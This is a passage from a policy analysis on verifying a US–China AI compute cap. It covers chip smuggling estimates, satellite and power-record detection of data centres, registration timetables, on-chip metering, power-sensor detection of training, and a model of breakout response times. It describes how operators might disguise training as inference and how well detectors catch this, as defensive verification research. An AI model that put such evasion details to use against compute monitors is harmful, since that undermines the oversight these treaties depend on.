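Epoch estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts doubtful allegations and then scales up for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The scaling is mostly guesswork, since Epoch assumes that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diversion is detected. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

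Epoch's estimate is compatible with ChinaTalk's, but the two aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch based much of its dealer model on the same work. Both estimates are also sensitive to single cases. When US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, ChinaTalk's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

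Trade statistics provide a separate check on chip counts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors could make the same comparison for other countries cheaply and without entering any buildings.

Smuggling also makes honest declaration harder. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so Chinese owners may have little to fear from telling their own government about them. But a register with serial numbers would let the US government identify the American and South-East Asian companies that had supplied the chips. The parties would probably need to agree that prosecutors couldn't use the register, or some owners would leave chips off it to protect their suppliers.

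Counting Chinese chips is a different problem because their production doesn't appear in American companies' accounts. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese makers. Epoch AI's sales count includes Huawei, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, but omits Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which make up the remaining 200,000 or so. It's also unclear whether Chinese chips run as fast as their makers claim, so the conversion to H100-equivalents could be wrong even where the number of chips is right.

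Estimates of China's future chip production depend mainly on memory. The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis think Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processor dies a year if they devoted all their advanced capacity to them. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Because memory limits how many chips can be finished, inspectors in Chinese factories should count it as well as processors.

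These gaps will matter more over time. DeepSeek is planning a data centre of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. A count based on Nvidia's sales would miss its Huawei chips, although the building would be easy to find by satellite.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would appear in the register under Malaysia or another host country if the parties recorded only locations, and would not appear at all if the host stayed outside the agreement. The register needs to name the user as well as the site, and the main host countries would have to take part.

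### A 16,000-chip site and a 32-chip room

Satellites and electricity records are much better for finding large sites than small ones. The table compares two clusters, one that could break a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a year and one that could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server brings that to about 1 kilowatt per chip, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. The table adds an assumed 25% for cooling.

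| | 16,000 chips | 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the chips alone | 11 MW | 22 kW |
| Power for complete servers | 16 MW | 32 kW |
| Power including cooling | 20 MW | 40 kW |
| Space | About 3,200 m² | One or two server racks |
| Visible cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Ordinary air conditioning |

The large site draws 20 megawatts, so it needs a high-capacity grid connection and must get rid of a lot of heat. Cooling towers are a useful sign because few small buildings have them. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. An array of towers beside a 3,200-square-metre hall would stand out in a satellite image, and thermal images could show the heat. The 32-chip room uses less power than a large supermarket and has no distinctive equipment outside.

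Data centres quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten think that satellites can find most sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents when no one is trying to hide them. At 1,000, the chillers look like those on hospitals and hotels, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Their threshold of 10,000 is based largely on one test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but sites would be harder to find if a state tried to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

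Satellite images also show power and cooling rather than chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment. In images from August 2026, coloured streaks on the cooling-tower fans showed that the fans were turning, which helped Epoch AI judge that one of the buildings was operating. Epoch AI combined satellite images with company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. If it held H100s at 1 kilowatt each, it would have 170,000, so an analyst who guesses the wrong chip can be out by a factor of two. That is one reason why the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as one tool among several.

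Electricity records can narrow the search if utilities cooperate. In a 2023 study, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though this probably undercounts China's. Inspectors could work through a list of that size, even if it also included cryptocurrency mines and other sites that use power around the clock. Smaller sites are harder to find. The study estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and a 40-kilowatt room falls below even that level, so inspectors would have to pick it out from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

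### Evidence from people and from the chips themselves

Small sites leave fewer physical traces, so inspectors have to rely more on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement and gives more weight to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think these methods could begin with little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A 16,000-chip site involves builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, while a handful of people could run a 32-chip room. The study is limited to thousands of chips running for months, so its optimistic assessment doesn't extend to sites that small.

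A tip about an undeclared data centre is useful only if someone can follow it up. One way to do this is a challenge inspection, in which one party demands to visit a suspected site at short notice. Inspectors would recognise a large data centre as soon as they went inside, so the difficulty is identifying the right site and getting access quickly.

Governments could also check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering. Existing chips would need a firmware update, which their owners could refuse. Location checks could help governments track chips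 held by companies and other private owners, but they can't show that a hostile state has declared all its chips.

Scher and colleagues rate these methods in two tables, one for a government rounding up chips in its own country and one for foreign states checking that it has done so. In the summary below, "strong" means very useful and "partial" means somewhat useful but not reliable. The numbers are in H100-equivalents.

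| Evidence | Government searching at home | Foreign states checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Strong at 16 and above | Strong at 16 and above |
| Supply-chain records | Strong at 1,000 and above, partial below | Strong at 16 and above |
| Inspections | Strong at 100 and above, partial at 16 | Same |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong at 10,000 and above, partial at 1,000 | Same |
| Electricity use | Partial at 10,000 and above | Strong at 10,000 and above |
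| Interviews and human intelligence | Strong at 100 and above, partial at 16 | Partial at 16 and above |
| Whistleblowers | Partial at 16 and above | Strong at 16 and above |
| Firmware location checks | Partial at 16 to 100 | Same |
| Black-market monitoring | Strong at 16 to 100, partial at 1,000 | Strong at 16 to 10,000 |

These ratings are judgements, and the ones for foreign states look too generous. Mandatory reporting gives foreign inspectors a list to check, but they can't tell from it whether the government that collected the reports left something out. The rating for supply-chain records is also odd. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to see complete sales records and foreign inspectors to spot-check samples, yet they rate the records higher for foreign inspectors when clusters are small. The realistic hope of finding a 16-chip cluster that a state wants to hide is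 probably a whistleblower or an intelligence source.

### Is the registration schedule credible?

Scher and colleagues would register the largest clusters first:

| Deadline | Clusters to register | Time for a cluster at the lower limit to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

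The last deadline, two years, conflicts with the treaty text in the same draft, which requires states to locate and register every cluster above 16 within 120 days. The negotiators would have to pick one, and two years is more realistic.

The first deadline, day 10, is plausible for declarations. Large companies know where their chips are, and Scher and colleagues assume that governments will already have been tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement starts. But foreign inspectors couldn't verify everything that quickly, and most declarations would still be unchecked by then. There are between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres above 1 megawatt, which is roughly the power a 1,000-chip site uses. Many contain no AI chips, but visiting even 1,300 in ten days would mean 130 visits a day, whereas START I inspectors made hundreds over several years.

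Moving the chips would also take time. The plan lets large sites stay where they are but requires owners to move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into monitored facilities, some of which may not have been built yet.

Each registration deadline falls just before the smallest clusters in its group could break the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, but larger clusters in the same group could break it well before the deadline. A cluster of 900 chips could reach the cap in 13 days and wouldn't have to register until day 100. By then it could have done nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. The parties should know that the schedule permits this modest breach.

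Scher and colleagues expect most chips to come under monitoring early because a few very large clusters hold most of the total. Their projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with many small clusters and a few huge ones, fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The fit is probably about right for the United States but less certain for China, where the known clusters are only a lower bound and the data omit any secret ones.

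A looser cap would make the timetable much easier to meet. With a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1,000-chip cluster would need about 16 years to exceed it, so the parties could spend the first year checking sites with more than 10,000 chips and leave the smaller ones until later, unless someone linked many small clusters together.

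## Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors can use a register to locate the chips, but they still have to find out whether any of those chips are training a model above the cap. The owner could show them by giving them access to everything on the machines, including the model's parameters, the code, customers' messages and any military work. No government would agree to that, because a rival who copied the parameters would have the model. Workload verification means checking for training above the cap while seeing much less of what is on the machines.

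If the checks fail, the parties can still switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues would let a country keep using its AI chips only as long as inspectors could verify that the use was permitted. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback, wherever doubt remains, is to power the machines off and have inspectors confirm that they stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner. But neither the United States nor China is likely to sign an agreement that shuts most of its data centres, so the checks have to be good enough for the machines to keep running.

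### The operator's log and six ways to test it

Baker and colleagues start from a confidential log in which a data centre's operator declares which models, data and code ran on its chips. The log can mislead inspectors if an entry is false, for example if chips listed as running models for customers were used for training, or if the entries are all true but leave out some of what the chips did. Inspectors need to test for both, and to check that the declared work is within the rules.

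Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps, which copy data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

They think each layer, fully built, could verify an agreement by itself, and a cheat would have to get past all of them. They call the layers "largely independent", which seems overstated, because if a government confined a violation to a small, loyal team, whistleblowing and interviews would probably both fail, and intelligence work would get harder too.

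Of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven would put inspectors inside data centres, four include monitoring features on the chips, and only three would re-run declared work. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. That is true, but relying more on physical access forces the owner to expose more secrets.

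### Security features inside the chip

AI chips already have some of the features inspectors would want. Secure boot is meant to stop a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Since system software controls how the chip behaves, an approved version could make the chip record its work and sign each record with a secret key held in the hardware. Confidential computing lets two parties feed encrypted data to a program that both have read in advance, and gives them only the result. An inspector could use this to check that a training run stayed under the cap without seeing the model.

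No other method gives such a direct view of the computation, but inspectors have to trust a chip that belongs to the party they are inspecting. American inspectors would be relying on a signature from a Huawei chip, and Chinese inspectors on one from an Nvidia chip. Such features also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but usually not those in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $600 billion.

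In a pilot with Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests. That is encouraging, but Anthropic wasn't trying to defeat the hardware, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would be.

A meter that counts operations would reveal less than a full log. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip each track a usage allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be physically exposed.
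- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure watches everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- Software reads the performance counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest design and the easiest to cheat, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

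Some designs would also make a chip stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. That would disable hidden chips as well as declared ones, but it would give whoever issued the licences the power to shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, and letting the owner's chips issue the licences while inspectors watch.

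### Sensors on the power supply

Devices outside the AI chip avoid the need to trust the chip itself. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in TIME that a small group of engineers was working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Two test results followed that autumn, both from a single Nvidia H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which provides instrumented hardware for this research.

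In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that they had used a chip's power draw to tell training, inference and non-AI computing apart. They clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables, made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and trained a classifier to identify the type of work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before. Training is recognizable mostly because the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of each step. During the update, the chip moves a lot of data and does relatively little arithmetic, so its power draw dips in a way that inference doesn't produce.

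Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time. Adding a second rule based on the power dip raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If the slowdown were the same in a large cluster, a run that normally needs 16,000 chips would need about 22,000 to 52,000 to finish on time. The hardest disguise to detect changes only a small set of parameters, so it is better suited to modifying an existing model than to training a new one. It therefore threatens a limit on post-training more than a cap on large runs.

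*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 24 November 2026) describes a detector that flags anything that differs from a recording of the declared work, rather than one taught what training looks like. Inspectors therefore don't need to guess in advance how a cheat might disguise a run. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

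One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if every chip had a similar rate, a site with 16,000 chips would produce about 1,800 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips triggered alarms together, as they would in a large training run. This would work less well if legitimate changes in workload also triggered alarms on many chips at once.

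Kimpson's method also depends on a good recording of the honest work. When he left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When the recording included training, the monitor could miss later training with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors can test a monitor by running some known training, but Kimpson found cases where a monitor passed that test and still missed disguised training, so inspectors would have to control the chip while they recorded the honest work.

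Each study used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Neither tested an operator who kept adjusting the disguise in response to the detector. Nobody has shown that the method works across thousands of chips running a frontier model.

The probe can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of AI models. In Gargiulo and Kulp's own tests, accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256 of their 10 million samples a second, or about 39,000 a second. This suggests that the parties could reduce the risk by agreeing on a slower sensor, which would still recognise training but pick up less of everything else.

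### Recording and limiting network traffic

Taps on the cables between chips could show whether the traffic matches the declared work. Engineers would have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips to capture all of that traffic. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less, and encrypted traffic is useful only if the operator shares the key.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead. Their device computes a hash of the data entering or leaving it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and from which the data is practically impossible to recover. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and the operator must send the matching data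 to a secure facility, where a computer checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

Neither side has to trust a processor the other controls. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that only hashes get out. The device also rewrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal. When it needs random numbers for this, each side commits to a value before either reveals its own, so neither can choose the result.

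This is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables, but it doesn't stop the work itself. R1's parameters take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, and a hidden channel carrying a million bits a second would need two months to move them. Someone with a storage drive could move them in an afternoon, so inspectors would also have to control what people carry out of the building.

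A cheaper approach is to limit the data traffic between groups of chips, because training across groups requires far more of it than serving customers does. A thousand-token answer is a few kilobytes of text, while the corrections from one training step on a model of R1's size can come to hundreds of gigabytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into pods of 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside. The pods could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could check the links by examining the cables, without seeing the code.

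Slow links between pods could help a lot to enforce a loose cap but would help little with a strict one. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, one pod of 128 H100s would need about 124 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three months to reach 10²⁴. Better methods for training across slow connections would make the links less effective in both cases.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check that log entries are true by picking some at random and repeating the computation. They need the operator's model and data for this, so both sides have to trust the place where it happens. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the inspected side guards the surrounding room and controls what leaves it. Scher and Thiergart say that computing infrastructure trusted by both sides would be hard to achieve.

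A small sample can catch a large violation. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents logs its work in blocks of 1,000 chip-hours. A block can then hold 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up about 2,800 blocks, each of which needs a false entry. If inspectors re-run a share *s* of all blocks, chosen at random, and *k* blocks are false, then

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

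| Secret training run | False blocks | 0.01% re-run | 0.1% re-run | 1% re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 278 | 3% | 24% | 94% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,778 | 24% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 27,778 | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The size of the data centre doesn't affect these chances, but larger sites need more trusted chips to check them. Re-running 0.1% of this site's work would keep about 100 trusted chips busy all year. Doing the same for all of the roughly 14 million American H100-equivalents would take about 14,000. That is nearly enough to break a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ operations within a year, so the trusted clusters would need monitoring too.

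The table assumes that re-running a false block always exposes it. If re-running exposed a false block only half the time, the chance of catching the 10²⁵ run with a 0.1% sample would fall from 94% to 75%. Even accurately reported work may not repeat exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat can try to keep false results within that tolerance. The problem gets worse if the operator uses Huawei chips and the inspectors will trust only their own hardware.

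Re-running also can't find work that the operator leaves out. An operator could report real work, overstate how long it took, and train in the time left over, and every re-run would still match. Baker and colleagues would therefore use power sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did in total, and compare that with the log. They accept some error, which can be large in absolute terms. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the computing at the 100,000-chip site, the missing 5% could supply 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is below a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but 160 times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

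Small gaps also add up across a country. One per cent of American capacity could do about 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. But a cheater would have to link many sites to use that capacity for a single run, and the traffic between them should reveal the run.

### Evidence from staff

Whistleblowing and interviews need little preparation. Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower programme in which employees could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared. An engineer who knew a building was training models in March would then notice if the log recorded it as serving customers. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to keep a potential whistleblower away from them. Interviewers would ask only agreed questions, to protect unrelated secrets.

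Whistleblowing is a promising way to detect violations because frontier projects have employed many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A violation might also require people to tamper with sensors or chips, which would create more witnesses. But fewer people will need to know about a violation as AI systems do more of the engineering. A Chinese engineer who reported her own government to American inspectors would also be taking an enormous risk, whatever the whistleblower programme promised her.

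Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own inspections. But a state may be unwilling to reveal how it knows, so its evidence may not persuade anyone else.

### How soon the technical methods could be ready

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build all six layers. They expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to cheating until there is substantial progress on research and infrastructure, including hostile testing.

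Ansari's taxonomy rates each of 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring are deployable now. Recognising training from its signals is deployable now if the operator cooperates, but only near-term if the operator may cheat. Metering on the chip still requires research and development. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

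Ansari concludes from this that the hardware most useful for verifying a treaty is also the least mature. He worries that by the time the hardware is ready, chip-making may no longer be concentrated in a few places. This is a strong argument against waiting for perfect chips, but the worry applies less to sensors, taps and slow links, which inspectors could add to existing machines. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of sealed monitoring processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

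In April, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The autumn tests provide figures for both, although the power-cable tests cover just one chip.

The field is still small. A 2026 forum post, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes it as short of talent, funding and coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a "red team" that would try to defeat the devices, control its own test plan and have a duty to publish failures. Amodo would benefit from more spending on this work, but the request is sensible because a government has little reason to trust a monitor that only its designers have tried to fool.

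### When proving compliance endangers security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the wider problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms race is expensive, so two rivals should often prefer to agree on the balance they would have reached anyway, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because an agreement needs monitoring, and the monitoring that would reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack or defeat the state that allows it. If a state would have to show more than it safely can, the two sides will not sign an agreement, even if both want lower limits.

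They support this with evidence from Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, the inspections that could prove disarmament also exposed the security services protecting Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence exploited that access. The 1972 nuclear arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union were easier to agree on because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, without sending anyone inside.

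AI training looks like a hard case on this theory, because satellite images can't show whether a data center is doing training or inference. Privacy-preserving checks try to let inspectors verify what happens inside without seeing it. In principle, these checks protect well against theft, because an inspector who receives only hashes and a pass or fail result can't copy a model or read customers' messages.

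They help less with other kinds of exposure. Inspectors would still learn where the data centres are, how heavily each side uses them and perhaps how much of that use is military. The exchange of coordinates under START I suggests that exposing locations need not prevent a deal. A rival could also hide a transmitter or a means of sabotage in a monitoring device. Both sides would want to take sample devices apart, but neither could be sure of finding a well-hidden flaw. The design by Cankaya and colleagues reduces this problem by letting each side watch the other's equipment, but inspectors would still have to monitor the building.

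If the secure facility reports a violation, the accusing state may have only a "fail" result to show other governments. The accused state can blame a malfunction, and settling the dispute would require the secret material the system was built to hide. The parties would need to agree in advance on who could see more after a failed test.

Military data centres are the hardest to check. Each government would probably want to exempt its own, but 16,000 exempt H100-equivalents could exceed a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. One compromise would be to divide military chips into pods with slow outside links. Inspectors would count the chips and check the cables without seeing what the chips were computing. That seems tolerable for a loose cap. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need to know what each pod was computing, which would bring back Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspections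 thorough enough to verify compliance can also expose military secrets.

The table sorts the methods by when states could use them. Most of the two-year entries are judgements based on existing parts and early tests, assuming governments start paying for the work now. The last group includes the inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

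| When | Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Switching chips off under inspection | That the chips are doing nothing | Ends their permitted use too |
| Now | Resident inspectors and cameras | That chips and cables stay in place; more if inspectors can see the code | Exposes secrets as access grows |
| Now | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | That a violation has occurred, if someone reveals it | Small, loyal teams |
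| Now | Billing records and site power use | Rough size and timing of the work | Depends on honest records; can't reliably identify training |
| Within about two years | Slow links between pods of chips | That pods can't efficiently join a large run | Too weak for a strict cap |
| Within about two years | Current sensors on chips | Whether activity looks like training | False alarms at scale; untested on large clusters |
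| Within about two years | Hashes of traffic at the site's edge | That outgoing data match the declared work | Doesn't stop secret work inside |
| Within about two years | Re-running samples in a trusted cluster | That log entries are true | Misses work left out of the log |
| Within about two years | Sealed monitoring processors fitted to existing chips | That chips are doing the declared work | Tampering; distrust of the device |
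| Only with new chips | Signed work records secure against a state | What each chip computed | Requires trust in the chip's designer and factory |
| Only with new chips | Tamper-resistant operation meters and licences | How much each chip has computed, and whether it may continue | Five and a half to eight years; power to shut down a rival's chips |
| Only with new chips | Inference-only chips | That the chip is impractical for training | Older training chips remain in use for years |

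## Judging whether a violation would be found in time

A warning from a sensor or a whistleblower helps a government only if it arrives while the government can still respond. Inspectors need time to find the violation, officials need time to decide whether they believe the evidence, and the country needs time to act. An agreement protects its members if

detection time + decision time + time to act < response window

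The response window runs from the start of a breakout until the breakout has a decisive effect. The number of hidden chips determines only part of its length. 16,000 hidden H100-equivalents would take a year to exceed a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 64,000 would take three months. But a model just above the cap may not threaten anyone. Governments fear that a rival will gain a lead it can use, and how soon that happens depends on how far behind the rival starts and how fast it catches up.

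### The same response can pass and then fail

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that both stop developing more capable AI. In the main example, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, because both countries have kept installing chips.

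Suppose inspectors take six months to find the secret programme, the leader's government takes one month to decide, and its developers take two months to restart, for a total of nine months. If the follower starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, the leader restarts three months before the follower would draw level. If the follower starts a year later, it draws level about twelve days before the leader restarts.

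A promise to detect any breakout within a year may be too weak, even if it looks adequate at signing. In Gan's example of a failure, inspectors find a breakout ten months after it begins, which meets that standard but is too late. The leader is also safe if the pause is scheduled to end before the follower can catch up. By that reasoning, a pause of less than 12 months would pass the test without any monitoring. Renewing it would be riskier because the next period would begin with more chips in place.

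Nuclear inspectors already work to deadlines of this kind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the IAEA times its visits to catch a diversion of nuclear material before anyone could finish a weapon. It visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics say these intervals are out of date because enrichment has become faster. The inspection intervals in an AI agreement would probably become outdated sooner.

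The nuclear record also suggests that one month is optimistic for the decision. The IAEA concluded that a building in Syria had "very likely" been a secret reactor several years after Israel bombed it. For 2021, the agency reported that it was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states under its strongest inspection agreements. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of secretly testing a missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until 2019. Delays like these would exceed a window of 8.6 months.

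Restarting could also take longer than two months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months. A leader that had retired its chips would have to rebuild within the window, while one that had kept them running inference could return them to training sooner.

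### How a follower catches up

Gan measures AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. He takes from the AI Futures Project the assumption that a developer at full speed needs 18 months to get from one to the other. Compute grows throughout, whether or not anyone is pausing:

K = K₀ × 2^(t/6)

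Here K is the compute a country has installed after t months and K₀ is the amount it started with, so compute doubles every six months. The leader's progress in a month is

θ × 10^A × √(xK)

where A is the leader's capability, x is the share of its compute that goes into capability research, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The term 10^A makes research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom, because AI does more of the work. The square root means that a developer needs four times the compute to double its speed.

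The follower progresses in two ways:

a × 2^(t/12) × 10^B + δ × (A − B)

B is the follower's capability. The first part of its growth comes from the follower's own research, which has speed a when t and B are both zero. The follower's research capacity doubles every year because it scales with the square root of compute, which doubles every six months. The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns or copies from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap between them each month and stops if the follower pulls ahead.

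In the main example the leader halts at A = 0 and the follower starts at B = −0.058, which is six months behind. Gan sets a at 0.0016 and δ at 0.106. At first the follower's own research adds about 0.0014 a month and diffusion adds 0.0062, or 81% of its progress. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the last stretch is slow. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, the time to close a gap G would be

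catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is why it can take 12 months to close a six-month lead. But the 12 months is an input. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project and chose a and δ to reproduce it, so his model can show how the figure changes during a pause but can't confirm the starting value. The six-month lead is closer to current evidence, since Finke uses an estimate of about seven months for the American lead over China.

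Two years into the pause, the gap is the same size and diffusion is as fast as before. But the follower's research capacity has quadrupled, so at the start of a breakout its own research would add about 0.0056 a month, and it would need only 5.74 months to catch up. Anyone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change, yet the leader would have less than half as long to respond as before.

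### What the leader can do alone

Under the same equations, the leader in Gan's simulation can pause without any agreement for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. If it moves its research compute to safety during those months, the chance of a global catastrophe is 29%, compared with 80% when both countries race. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers the chance only slightly further, to 27%. Mutual restraint matters because it can last longer. The chance of catastrophe falls to 7% if both pause for 24 months and 2.3% if both pause for 36.

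These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening against it. If the follower instead continues to the top by itself, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead only if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, the leader must use about 0.86% of its compute for capability research to do this. If it uses 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

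How the leader slows down also matters. Ignoring the follower, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is near the top of the scale and most dangerous, so the follower catches up then and both programmes are dangerous at once. Putting a steady 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety spreads the delay more evenly and gives a global chance of 41%.

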